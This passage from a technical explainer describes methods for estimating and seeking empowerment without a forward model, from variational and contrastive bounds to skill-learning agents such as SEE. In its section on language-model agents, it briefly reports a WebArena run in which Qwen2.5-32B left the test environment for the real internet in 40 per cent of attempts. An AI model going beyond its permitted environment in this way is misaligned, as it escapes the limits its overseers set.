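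*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* sets out two inequalities that explain why the lopsided decoder's estimate falls short of the cell's empowerment. The estimate is at most the information that the agent's current policy carries, and that information is at most the empowerment. Here the estimate is 1.13 bits, the policy carries 1.5 bits, and the empowerment is 1.58 bits.

### Sampling the transition probabilities

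Mohamed and Rezende applied this bound to empowerment in 2015. They saw that it removes the need to know the transition probabilities, which becomes clear when one writes out the average in full:

average of log q = Σ ω(a | s) p(s' | s, a) log q(a | s, s'), summing over actions and outcomes

Here ω(a | s) is the distribution from which the agent draws its actions. The transition probability p(s' | s, a) appears only as a weight outside the logarithm. The agent can therefore take an action, observe the next state, use the decoder to compute the probability of that action, and record the logarithm. Over many trials, each outcome occurs about as often as its transition probability implies, so a plain average of the recorded values has the right weights.

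The forward form of empowerment can't be estimated from experience alone. It averages log [p(s' | s, a) / p(s' | s)], so even after seeing an outcome, the agent still has to know how probable that outcome was.

Suppose that each move in the corridor fails one time in five. The agent doesn't need to know this figure, because a fifth of its attempts to move will leave it where it was. From those experiences, a decoder can learn that when the agent is still in its old cell, it tried to move one time in six and otherwise stayed or pressed the button. With this decoder and actions chosen with equal probability, the bound is 1.01 bits. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm's first estimate was the same, but computing it required querying a model.

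However, the agent must still act, and its estimates for states it has never visited depend on the networks generalising from similar states.

### What a finite sample can get wrong

The bound holds only on average, so an estimate from a limited number of experiences can exceed the true information. Suppose the agent with the lopsided decoder takes four actions, which happen to be left, right, stay and stay. Its estimate is 1.92 bits, which is more than the true information and even the empowerment of the cell. Over many more actions, the estimate would settle at 1.13 bits.

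A more serious error arises if the agent tests the decoder on the same experiences it used for training. After four tries in the cell with the random machine, a flexible decoder can memorise which action went with which landing place. The estimate is then close to 2 bits, as it was with the table of counts, although the true value is zero. If the same decoder assigns a probability of 97 per cent to the memorised action and 1 per cent to each of the others, the bound averages about −3 bits on new experiences. This is useless as a measurement, but it is below the true value. Testing the decoder on new experiences therefore protects the agent from this kind of overestimate.

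The number of samples also limits how much mutual information an estimate can guarantee. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods whose estimate stays below the true mutual information at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. It proves that with N samples, such an estimate will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. This limit matters little for the agents described so far, since a million samples would allow an estimate of about 47 bits. The proof also depends on the possibility that a variable has much less entropy than the samples suggest. An agent that guesses its own actions can rule this out because it knows how it chose them.

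### Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm

A decoder alone gives a bound for whatever distribution of actions the agent happens to use. To estimate empowerment, the agent also has to find the best distribution. Mohamed and Rezende do this with three networks, which they train together on recent experience:

1. **Collect transitions.** Record the starting state, the sequence of K actions that the agent took, and the state in which it ended up.
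2. **Train the decoder.** Adjust q to give as much probability as possible to the recorded sequences. This is ordinary supervised learning.
3. **Fit the distribution over action sequences.** Move probability towards the sequences that the decoder recognises easily from their outcomes.
4. **Train a network, ψ(s), that returns the empowerment of a state directly.**

The third and fourth steps rest on a convenient piece of mathematics. Let u(s, a) be the average of log₂ q(a | s, s') over the outcomes of a. If the decoder stays fixed, the best distribution gives each action a weight of 2 to the power u, divided by the total of all the weights:

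ω(a | s) = 2^u(s, a) / Z(s), and the estimated empowerment is log₂ Z(s)

In the corridor, a perfect decoder gives weights of 1 for left, 1 for right, ½ for staying and ½ for pressing the button. The weights add up to 3, and log₂ 3 is 1.58 bits, the same value as before. Dividing each weight by 3 gives probabilities of ⅓, ⅓, ⅙ and ⅙, which match those found by the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. They match because, as the paper's appendix shows, the update becomes the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm when the exact p(a | s, s') replaces the decoder.

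Adding up the weights is easy for four actions but not for a million sequences. Mohamed and Rezende avoid the sum by training a network h(a | s), whose probabilities always add up to 1, together with ψ(s), so that for each recorded transition

log q(a | s, s') ≈ log h(a | s) + ψ(s)

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. Because the probabilities in h already sum to 1, ψ must equal log Z(s) for the two sides to match. For "stay" in the corridor, the left side is −1 and the right side is log₂ ⅙ + log₂ 3, also −1. After training, the agent can estimate a state's empowerment by running ψ once, without trying out any sequences. This estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the network can err in either direction.

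They also limit the entropy of the action distribution. Without a limit, the spread of a continuous distribution can grow forever during training.

The decoder outputs a sequence one action at a time, using the previous action to help choose the next. For a ten-step sequence in the corridor, it chooses among four actions ten times instead of choosing once among 1,048,576 sequences. The method can also work from images. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible configurations, far too many for the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, but the computation needed to run a neural network depends mainly on the network's size.

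A decoder also has fewer possibilities to distinguish than a model of p(s' | s), as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains, because few actions could have caused a given transition. On a grid, only one move leads from a cell to a given neighbour, but a central cell has four possible next states. A simple network that predicts their average would output a point somewhere between the four. The argument is weaker for long sequences, though. Of the corridor's ten-step sequences, 184,756 end in the cell where they started, and a perfect decoder would have to assign each of them the right probability.

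### How close did the estimates come?

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in three grid environments with at most 400 states each: a large room, a cross-shaped room and a pair of rooms. The agent had five actions and looked five steps ahead, so there were 3,125 possible action sequences. Their method took only 20 by 20 pixel images of the environments as input.

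The maps of empowerment matched closely. Both methods put the highest values in the middle of the large room, at the centre of the cross and near the doors between the two rooms. For the pair of rooms, the reported correlation was 1.00 and the R² was 0.90. The estimates rose and fell almost exactly in step with the true values, but the lower R² suggests that they were off by some consistent amount or factor. This makes no difference to an agent looking for the place with the highest empowerment, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know the empowerment in bits.

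They then tried environments with too many states for exact calculation, where they could judge only whether the results made sense:

- A fixed box lowered empowerment around it, and a box that the agent could push raised it.
- In two rooms separated by a locked door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.
- When lava flowed into a maze, the agent saved itself by building a wall across a corridor.
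- In a 3D simulation with continuous movement, the agent fled from a predator that was chasing it.

Before each move in the lava experiment, the agent compared the expected empowerment after each of nine possible actions. Besides an estimate of each state's empowerment, an agent that chooses this way needs either to predict the outcome of each action or to try them all first.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) classifies the method as a model-free approximation of open-loop empowerment, where "model-free" means that it doesn't learn a separate model of the dynamics. But Mohamed and Rezende's appendix describes two versions that use a forward model. One samples action sequences, runs each through the model several times and reweights them as in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The other uses a differentiable model, as Karl and colleagues later did. Both versions were less efficient,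 so Mohamed and Rezende left them out of the main paper. They said they would still ideally prefer a model, which could help an agent transfer its knowledge to other environments and perhaps learn faster.

Variational bounds have since become the usual choice for continuous actions and states because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the capacity of a continuous channel is known only in a few special cases.

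### Picking the right outcome from a list

Some actions are too complicated for a decoder to infer. If an agent acts by writing text, the decoder would have to calculate the probability of every sentence the agent might have written. Poole and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the Barber-Agakov bound, because a decoder is hard to build when what it has to infer has many dimensions and the evidence leaves much of it uncertain.

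Contrastive estimators replace the open question with a multiple-choice one. The network receives an action and K candidate outcomes, of which one really followed the action and the others come from different occasions. It gives each candidate a score, f, and training raises the score of the true outcome relative to the rest. The most common version, InfoNCE, estimates mutual information as

average of log₂ [e^f(true outcome) ÷ mean of e^f over all K candidates]

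Poole and colleagues proved that, in expectation, this too is a lower bound. However good the network is, the estimate can't exceed log₂ K, which is 8 bits with 256 candidates. The true outcome is one of the K candidates, so the mean is at least 1/K of the true outcome's value, and the ratio of that value to the mean can't exceed K.

The estimate falls short even below that ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, derived a tighter limit. If the true mutual information is I bits, then

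InfoNCE ≤ I − log₂ [1 + (2^I − 1) / K]

The corridor's empowerment is 1.58 bits, but the estimate can reach at most 1 bit with four candidates, even though log₂ 4 is 2, and at most 1.54 bits with 64. It falls short because the corridor has only three outcomes, so one of the wrong candidates is often the same cell as the right one. Other estimators avoid this limit, but Poole and colleagues found that they vary much more from one sample to the next when the mutual information is large.

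One can instead try to estimate the mutual information directly from the scores. A perfect score would be the logarithm of how many times likelier the action makes an outcome. But adding the same number to every score for one action leaves the InfoNCE value unchanged, so training doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores. Ryu and colleagues fix the level by adding "none of the candidates is the true outcome" as a possible answer to the test. In their experiments, this gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information but didn't improve the representations for other tasks.

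### Estimating someone else's empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant trained to increase a person's influence over future states without trying to work out what the person wants. The assistant learns two contrastive scores for each possible later state, one that takes the person's current action into account and one that doesn't. The first score minus the second estimates how much that action affected the future, and the assistant receives this difference as its reward.

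The scores are trained in both directions, so the network also has to pick the right state and action for a given outcome. With perfect training, this should leave only a constant error, which doesn't affect what the assistant learns to do.

In a grid where an assistant could move obstacles out of a simulated person's way, their method did about as well as an earlier empowerment method when there were two obstacles and much better when there were more. In all three kitchens of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that the assistant saw as images, it beat random behaviour, the earlier method and a method that infers rewards. In the smallest kitchen it scored 91, against 69 for a random assistant. The simulated people imitated recorded human play, and the method had to observe their actions.

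Myers and colleagues chose scores because learning a dynamics model becomes difficult in complex environments. Yet they describe the network behind the first score as "a sort of latent-space model". Given a candidate future state, the network estimates how much more likely the current actions make that state than usual, though it can't generate future states itself. A perfect version, combined with how common each state is overall, would give the probabilities of later states, up to the constant. A contrastive estimator therefore learns something close to a forward model from experience alone.

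### Measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* introduced EELMA in 2026. This method adapts the same pair of scores to agents that read and write text. It works from records of what an agent observed and did, and the agent itself never estimates or pursues empowerment. A text-embedding model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and two small networks produce the scores. The result is the agent's effective empowerment, which is the information its current action carries about the state at a random later time, given how it usually behaves.

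The researchers tested EELMA on two games, using 800 recorded attempts. In one, GPT-4o-mini had to cross a 5-by-5 grid containing four boxes. This game had three versions, and the model could push the boxes in only one of them. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the puzzle has 81 possible arrangements.

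Both games have few enough states to count transitions, so the researchers could compare EELMA's estimates with effective empowerment computed from a table of counts, which is a simple forward model. The rank correlation between the two across states ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They then had a language model reword the descriptions of the states. This ruins the table, because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different places. EELMA remained accurate, because similar descriptions have similar embeddings. The typical errors, measured against counts from the original descriptions, were:

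| Method | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, original descriptions | 0.056 bits | 0.158 bits |
| EELMA, reworded descriptions | 0.048 bits | 0.127 bits |
| Table of counts, reworded descriptions | 0.302 bits | 0.438 bits |

These errors are small, but so are the empowerment values. In later experiments on the same kinds of games, agents that reasoned step by step averaged 0.19 bits on a smaller grid and 0.29 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. EELMA is therefore better at ranking states than at estimating their exact values. The table is also only an estimate from a limited number of games, so agreement with it doesn't show how close either method is to the true values.

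Part of EELMA's error may come from an unknown offset in its scores. EELMA trains the scores in only one direction, so this offset can differ between observations and actions. According to the paper, the offset should vanish as K grows. But a larger K doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself, because the training still compares scores only with one another.

The researchers also applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of realistic websites where agents carry out tasks. Nobody can count the transitions there, so they checked whether agents with higher estimated empowerment earned more reward. They did on three of the four sites, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, but not on the shopping site. Across all sites and models, the correlation was 0.39. On one site, the model Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high estimated empowerment but did poorly because it navigated to the real internet in 40 per cent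 of its attempts. In a customer-service test, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they made up invalid commands and received many different error messages. Those commands did affect what the models saw next, so the problem is partly the use of empowerment to measure ability, and not only the estimate.

In a final test, the agent had to find a password and log in to a site's administration panel. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, while invalid attempts averaged −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure must be an estimation error. Even with this error, the estimate was higher for the step that gave the agent access to much more of the site.

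## Can a policy trained only on experience seek out empowered states?

An agent that seeks control must estimate how much control each state offers, reach the states that offer the most, and carry out the options available there. Gregor and colleagues argued in 2016 that an option is useless to an agent that can't learn how to take it. Their method, Variational Intrinsic Control, therefore learns options from experience as closed-loop policies, which react to what happens along the way.

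### What an agent loses by not looking

In the checkerboard room, a wrong action sends the agent to a corner. Suppose that a valid move fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was. An agent that fixes its actions in advance can't check which colour it is on after each move, so it has to guess, and its best guess is right four times in five. Its chance of getting through ten actions without landing in the corner is 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent. Most of its sequences end in the same place, so the final state gives little information about which sequence it chose.

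An agent that doesn't check its position as it moves is less likely to reach its target, even where mistakes are harmless. If the corridor agent's moves fail just as often and it has ten steps to end up exactly three cells to the right, the best fixed sequence of moves succeeds 51 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent for an agent that checks its position after each step.

Gregor and colleagues measured the difference on grids that sometimes pushed the agent in a random direction. Both agents used the same algorithm, but the networks of the open-loop agent received only the starting state and the final state. The table converts their estimates of empowerment into the approximate number of places each agent could reliably reach:

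| Grid | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 × 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

On the largest grid, this is a difference between 2.2 and 5.5 bits. The exact figures deserve some caution because the version of the algorithm that produced them has its own bias in random environments.

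### Learning skills from their outcomes

Gregor and colleagues call their closed-loop policies options, though most later researchers call them skills. In the first version of the method, the agent draws a code z, follows the policy π(a | s, z) until the skill ends in some state s_f, and then receives the reward

log₂ q(z | s₀, s_f) − log₂ p(z | s₀)

Here q is a decoder that infers the code from the first and last states, and p is the probability that the agent drew that code. This is again the variational lower bound, with a skill in place of an action, so the average reward estimates the effective empowerment of the skills. The agent needs only the states it has visited, so no network has to predict them.

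The first test used 30 equally likely skills on a noisy grid. When the decoder identifies a skill with certainty, the reward is log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. If two skills end in the same cells, the decoder can at best assign each a probability of ½, and the reward for each is 3.91 bits. Reinforcement learning therefore favours skills that end in different cells, and after training each skill led to its own small area of the grid.

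This version was hard to train with neural networks because the reward depends on the decoder, which changes as the agent learns. Gregor and colleagues got it to work by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. They also developed a second version, in which the decoder infers each action from the final observation. Unlike codes, which mean nothing until the skills begin to differ, actions have a fixed meaning from the start.

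One experiment with the second version shows how little of the environment such an agent has to learn. The agent saw a picture of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, but the environment picked a new handwriting sample at random for each digit it displayed. There were 3.6 billion possible pictures but only 100 pairs of digits. Over ten actions, the agent's estimated empowerment was equivalent to 99.5 distinct outcomes. It had learned to tell the digits apart without any labels, because the digits were the part of the picture it could control. A forward model of the whole picture would also have had to capture the range of handwriting.

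Gregor and colleagues pointed out that an agent could use these estimates to look for states where it has more control, but they didn't train one to do so.

### Why distinct skills are not enough

Skill learning raises effective empowerment in the state where the skills begin. It doesn't reward the agent for beginning in a state that offers more control, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose an agent in the corner of a room has 30 skills, and the middle of the room offers the most control. If all 30 skills led to the middle, the agent would always reach the best state, but the decoder couldn't tell the skills apart and the reward would be zero. For the agent to earn a reward, its skills have to end in different places, most of which offer less control than the middle.

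Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, calculated both kinds of behaviour for a small grid with known dynamics. The agent needed a key from the end of a hallway to enter some of the cells. The policy that sought potential empowerment fetched the key, walked to the centre of the room and stayed there. The skills started from that point and spread out.

Skills can also lead an agent into states where it has hardly any control left. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) tested DIAYN, a skill-learning method that rewards an agent for visiting states from which a decoder can identify the skill in use. DIAYN was given 50 skills to learn in Half Cheetah, a simulation of a two-legged runner, and none of them produced running. Each skill held a fixed pose, and in many of these poses, such as lying on its back, the runner could barely move. The decoder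 could still tell the poses apart, so the skills did well on DIAYN's own objective.

Agents trained with the same method learned to hop and to balance in two other simulations. Božić and colleagues attribute this to the rules of those tasks, which end an episode as soon as the agent falls. In Half Cheetah, an agent can lie on its back for the whole episode and still collect its reward. They argue that the reward would have penalised this if the agent had switched skills during an episode, because any skill that started from a helpless pose would have been hard to distinguish from the others.

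### Skills Estimate Empowerment

Ji and colleagues, in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, developed this idea into a method for seeking empowered states. They published it in October 2026 and named it Skills Estimate Empowerment, or SEE. If the skills that start from a state lead to futures that are easy to tell apart, the state must offer at least that much control. One policy therefore learns skills, and a second policy looks for the states where those skills work best. Training repeats the following steps:

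1. Run the seeking policy for a fixed number of steps. Record the state it reaches as s₀.
2. Draw a random code z and follow that skill for the rest of the episode.
3. Train a decoder to identify the skill from s₀ and a state later in the episode.
4. Improve the skill policy, using the decoder's output as the reward.
5. Estimate the value of each skill from a given state, and average over several skills. This is the estimate of the state's potential empowerment.
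6. Improve the seeking policy, using that estimate as the reward.

Each code is a random direction, which one can picture as an arrow of length 1. The decoder contains a network, φ, that turns a state into a list of numbers with as many entries as the arrow. It scores a skill by how far the agent has travelled in the skill's direction on this learned map:

f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

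Contrastive training raises the score f of the skill that the agent followed relative to the scores of other skills. The algorithm then subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^f over random skills from this score to estimate log [q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)], where s₊ is the later state.

The value of a skill adds up these estimates over the future, giving less weight to later steps:

V(s₀, z) = (1 − γ) × expected value of Σₖ γᵏ log₂ [q(z | s₀, sₖ₊₁) / p(z)], with k starting at 0

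The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1, so they are also the probabilities of looking at the agent after one step, two steps and so on. V is therefore the average of the log ratio at a random later time. Averaging V over skills gives the variational lower bound:

average of V(s₀, z) over z ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

Suppose the corridor agent has three equally likely skills: keep going left, keep going right and stay. From an interior cell, the decoder can always identify the skill from the agent's later position, so each skill's value, and the average, is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the last cell on the left, going left and staying both leave the agent where it is. The decoder gives each a probability of ½, so their values fall to 0.58 bits and the average falls to 0.92. An agent rewarded with this average learns to step away from the wall.

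The inequality holds for any decoder if the values are exact, but SEE learns them with a network called a critic, which can err in either direction. In the continuous environments, the algorithm also relabels stored episodes with whichever skill seems to fit them best. This makes better use of the data, but Ji and colleagues observe that it biases the estimates and causes some skills to collapse into one another. They also prove that effective empowerment never falls from one round to the next if the start state is fixed, each improvement to the skills is exact and the decoder is perfect after every round. They note that these conditions don't hold with neural networks.

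The two policies share an episode because they depend on each other. The estimate for a state is useful only if the agent has practised its skills there, and the handover lets it practise wherever the seeking policy takes it. The decoder also has to match the current skills, so it trains only on recent episodes.

### A value for every state, but no next state

Once the critic is trained, the agent can look up the value of a state without acting in the environment. It feeds the state and eight random codes to the critic and averages the results. The seeking policy has its own critic, which estimates how much empowerment will follow over the long run if the agent takes a particular action now.

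Together, these networks rate states and compare actions, the two tasks for which the greedy controller of Salge and colleagues needed a forward model. But none of them can predict the state that an action will lead to. The decoder can calculate how well a later state fits a skill only after it is given that state.

The difference would matter if the environment changed. Suppose the corridor's dead button began to open a hatch. An agent with a forward model could correct one prediction and recalculate its empowerment in every cell. A SEE agent would need new episodes to learn skills that use the hatch, then more episodes for the higher values to spread to the cells from which it can reach the button.

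### What the agents learned to do

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in four simulated environments. Ant and AntSoccer take place in the same walled arena, which contains a ball and a four-legged robot. BuilderBench has a robotic gripper and three cubes. Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. At each step, its agent observes part of the world as 1,345 numbers and chooses among 17 actions.

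| Environment | Outcomes that count | Seeking policy (first 100 steps) | Skills (afterwards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 state variables | Walks to the middle of the arena | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the cubes | Moves behind the cubes and stays there | Knock them in different directions |
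| Craftax-Classic | Contents of the inventory | Gathers materials, builds a crafting table, makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

In Craftax-Classic, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, without any reward for them. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier agent with no reward from the game unlocked about 5.5. That agent, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), seeks situations whose future is hard to predict. It unlocked more achievements than three established exploration methods.

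The game's later achievements are difficult even for an agent that trains on explicit goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports that, after a billion steps, one such agent made a stone pickaxe in 91 per cent of its attempts but never made an iron one.

Some of the SEE agent's behaviour matches old predictions about empowerment. A dead agent controls nothing, so an agent that maximises empowerment should try to survive, and the SEE agent learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it built a "house" of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting. The pictures of houses come from selected episodes, though similar structures appeared in all five training runs.

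### Was it the missing model that helped?

A policy can evidently learn to seek empowered states without a forward model. These experiments don't establish whether it does so better than a policy with one.

In Ant, AntSoccer and BuilderBench, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two earlier methods for seeking empowerment: Mohamed and Rezende's decoder, and LatentGCE, which uses a latent forward model. In Ant, agents trained with either earlier method barely moved. In AntSoccer, they didn't reliably approach the ball. When the LatentGCE agent reached the ball, it sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the agent can do less with it. In BuilderBench, agents trained with either earlier method disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them.

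Both of these methods are open-loop. The decoder had to infer 30 actions in advance and LatentGCE had to predict the result of 100, while SEE's skills could react at every step. Being unable to react is a serious handicap for a legged robot, which has to keep correcting its movements. SEE also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and the two-stage episodes. Any of these differences could explain the result. Ji and colleagues also had to write much of the baselines' code themselves, since neither method had a complete public version.

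They first checked this code on two small problems, a pendulum and a ball in a box. LatentGCE found the most empowered states, with the pendulum upright and the ball in the centre, but the decoder method didn't. So in the only setting where either baseline worked, the successful baseline had a forward model.

A fairer test would give the same closed-loop skills to two agents, one with a forward model and one without. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) made a related comparison in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*. Their method replaces a full model of the environment with a simpler one that makes predictions in a compressed representation. It learned roughly as many skills as the leading algorithm with access to the full dynamics, including in highly random environments. This suggests that an agent can learn skills with much less than a simulator, but both methods had a model of some kind.

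The comparison in Craftax-Classic can't isolate the effect of a model either, because the earlier method of Mohamed and colleagues also works without a world model. The score also counts achievements from the whole episode, up to 900 steps of which belong to the skills, so it doesn't purely measure how well the agent seeks empowered states.

The agent in this experiment also had help that ordinary experience doesn't provide. To train the decoder, the algorithm copied the state of the game at the moment of the handover and ran new skills from the copy, so it could observe what several skills did from exactly the same state. An agent in the physical world can't do this, although one with a perfect forward model could simulate it. These copies added 0.9 simulated steps for every ordinary step, and the official count leaves them out, so a billion reported steps were really about 1.9 billion.

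A version without the copies still earned a high achievement score, but its empowerment estimates collapsed. Experience along a single timeline was therefore enough to produce much of the behaviour, but not a usable estimate of empowerment.

The achievements also depended on a change to the reward. The raw score f keeps rising as the agent travels further in its skill's direction, which encourages exploration, whereas the normalised score levels off once the skill is easy to recognise. Ji and colleagues started with the raw score and phased in the normalisation. After a billion steps, the normalisation had only 40 per cent of its full weight, so the agent was still learning partly from a reward that doesn't bound empowerment. The agent unlocked more than nine achievements when they used the raw score throughout. It did worst with the normalised score throughout, unlocking far fewer achievements,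 even though that score best matches the definition of empowerment.

Even the official count is a lot of experience. At one action per second, a billion actions would take almost 32 years. Ant and AntSoccer took 500 million steps each, and BuilderBench took 100 million. Jung and colleagues' agent, which learned a forward model, was balancing its pendulum after about 1,500 steps. A pendulum is far simpler than any of the other environments, so we can't tell from these figures how much experience a model would save. But nobody has yet shown that a method like SEE can learn from little data.

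Of the design choices that Ji and colleagues tested, the handover was essential. In one experiment, they trained the two policies in separate episodes with the same starting states. The skills were still meaningful from those states, but the seeking policy no longer reliably reached the middle of the arena in Ant or the cubes in BuilderBench. The agent had never practised its skills in those places, so it had no good estimate of how valuable the places were.

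### Infinite control over nothing much

In a continuous environment without noise, empowerment can be infinite because even the tiniest movements carry information, and no amount of experience can solve this problem.

Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove this with a simple construction. An agent has K skills, and each takes it in one step to a different target, where it remains. If one looks at the agent at a random time, there is a probability of 1 − γ that it is still at the start, which reveals nothing. Otherwise it is at a target, which reveals the skill completely. The information is therefore

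I = γ log₂ K

This formula doesn't depend on the distances between the targets, so its value is the same even if all K of them lie inside a ball of radius ε, however small. If there is room for infinitely many targets, the information is infinite.

Suppose 1,024 skills have targets within a millimetre of one point, and γ is 0.99. These skills carry 9.9 bits. If a task's reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the proof shows that the expected rewards of any two skills can differ by at most 2γε, or about 0.002 units. Two skills that go to opposite ends of a ten-metre corridor can differ in reward by almost ten units, but they carry less than 1 bit, so an agent that maximises information will prefer the 1,024 tiny movements.

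Ji and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for environments with finitely many states. If an agent learns its skills first and the reward is then drawn at random, without favouring any state, the expected reward from its best skill is at least an amount proportional to the information its skills carry. This is only a minimum and doesn't rank states reliably. In their example, one state has two skills that always reach different targets, which gives 1 bit. Another has three skills that each reach their own target 77 per cent of the time, which gives 0.57 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment would choose the first state, although the second would prepare it better for a random reward.

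Experiments with SEE show the continuous problem in practice. Ji and colleagues replaced their decoder with a more flexible one that could use any relationship between the first state and the later one. In Ant, the new decoder gave higher estimates of empowerment, but the agent explored less and no longer reached the middle of the arena. In AntSoccer, the skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version. In another variant, which trained the decoder on copied states as in Craftax-Classic, the Ant agent again reached high information values through small movements that took it almost nowhere.

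The usual remedy is to add noise. SEE adds it to the states when training the decoder, so the decoder can't rely on differences much smaller than the noise. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* adds it to the actions instead. Without this noise, the information in that method reaches its maximum as soon as no two skills pass through exactly the same state, even if their paths are close together. The noise makes nearby skills overlap, so only skills that lead to clearly different places count as distinct.

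However, someone has to choose the amount of noise. When the noise is small compared with the distance an agent can travel, halving it adds about one bit of empowerment per dimension the agent controls. A forward model wouldn't avoid this choice, because empowerment without noise would still be infinite even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics.

Ji and colleagues also had to choose which variables the agent should seek control over. In the arena, the robot went to the middle when they included all 42 variables, and to the ball when they included only the ball's position. In Craftax-Classic they left out health, hunger and thirst, because an agent that seeks control over its health has as much reason to learn how to lower it as how to raise it.

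## Where does estimation without a forward model break down?

Every method, with or without a forward model, needs a rule for how small a difference in outcome should count. Other problems, which appear mainly when an agent works from experience alone, involve chance, the burden of trying things out, places the agent has never been, and changes in the environment.

### When chance becomes part of the option

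In the second version of Variational Intrinsic Control, an option is the whole trajectory, every state the agent passes through and every action it takes, rather than a code the agent draws before it moves. Kwon (2020) showed in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that the reward for such an option omits a term when the environment is random.

Let Ω be the trajectory, s_f its final state, and hₜ everything that has happened up to step t. The full reward is

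log₂ p(Ω | s₀, s_f) − log₂ p(Ω | s₀)

Both probabilities are products over the steps of the trajectory. At each step the agent picks an action and the environment responds with a new state, so the reward splits into two sums:

Σₜ log₂ [p(aₜ | hₜ, s_f) / π(aₜ | hₜ)] + Σₜ log₂ [p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, s_f) / p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)]

Gregor and colleagues used only the first sum, with a decoder supplying the probability in the numerator. They omitted the second sum, which compares transition probabilities with and without knowledge of the final state.

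In a deterministic environment, the missing sum is zero. The next state is certain once the agent has acted, so both transition probabilities are 1 and the logarithm of their ratio is 0. But suppose a move to the right succeeds four times in five, and the agent ends up one cell to the right after a single step. Given that final state, the move must have succeeded, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8 and the reward is 0.32 bits too low. If the agent can reach a distant cell only by succeeding ten times in a row, the reward is 3.2 bits too low, so it undervalues distant destinations the most.

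Kwon proposed two corrections, and both use forward models. One network predicts the next state from the history and the action, and another makes the same prediction with the final state as an extra input. The ratio of their predicted probabilities gives the missing term. In the first correction, the networks assign a probability to every possible state, so the designer has to know how many states there are. The second adds a little noise to each state and represents the predictions as mixtures of ten Gaussians. The noise has to be small compared with the distance between neighbouring states, but too little makes training unstable. With either correction, the estimate is no longer a lower bound, because errors in the forward models can raise or lower it.

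In deterministic worlds shaped like a line, a grid and a branching tree, the original method and both corrections quickly reached the maximum. When Kwon made the same worlds random, only the corrected versions reached it. In a larger random grid with 35 rooms, the original method failed to reach the distant rooms, while the Gaussian version reached all of them.

Kwon then added a task to this grid. An ordinary room was worth 1 point, a special room was worth 100, and each step subtracted 0.1 points. The best strategy was to head for the special room, but to enter the nearest ordinary one if an unlucky move put the special room out of reach. The Gaussian version learned this strategy, but the original method and an agent trained on the task reward alone did not.

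The omission may not be a fault if the aim is to measure control. A trajectory includes its final state, so knowing the trajectory removes all uncertainty about the outcome. The mutual information is then H(S_f | s₀), the variety of final states, including variety that comes from luck. In the cell with the machine that throws the agent to one of four random places, the corrected reward averages 2 bits, while the original reward averages zero, which is the agent's true empowerment there. On average, the missing term equals the information that chance events give about the destination. An agent therefore loses nothing by the omission if it can make up for every failed move, so that failures never affect where it ends up.

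Kwon also measured success by the variety of final states, so the experiments show that the corrected agents spread out more widely, but not necessarily that they had more control.

Options that the agent fixes in advance do not have this bias. The reward for a skill compares the probability the decoder assigns to that skill's code only with the probability of drawing the code. The agent sets the second probability itself, so the reward contains no transition probability. Action sequences chosen in advance avoid the bias for the same reason. Kwon instead objects to fixed options because someone has to choose how many there are, and N codes can carry at most log₂ N bits.

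### The cost of comparing skill sets

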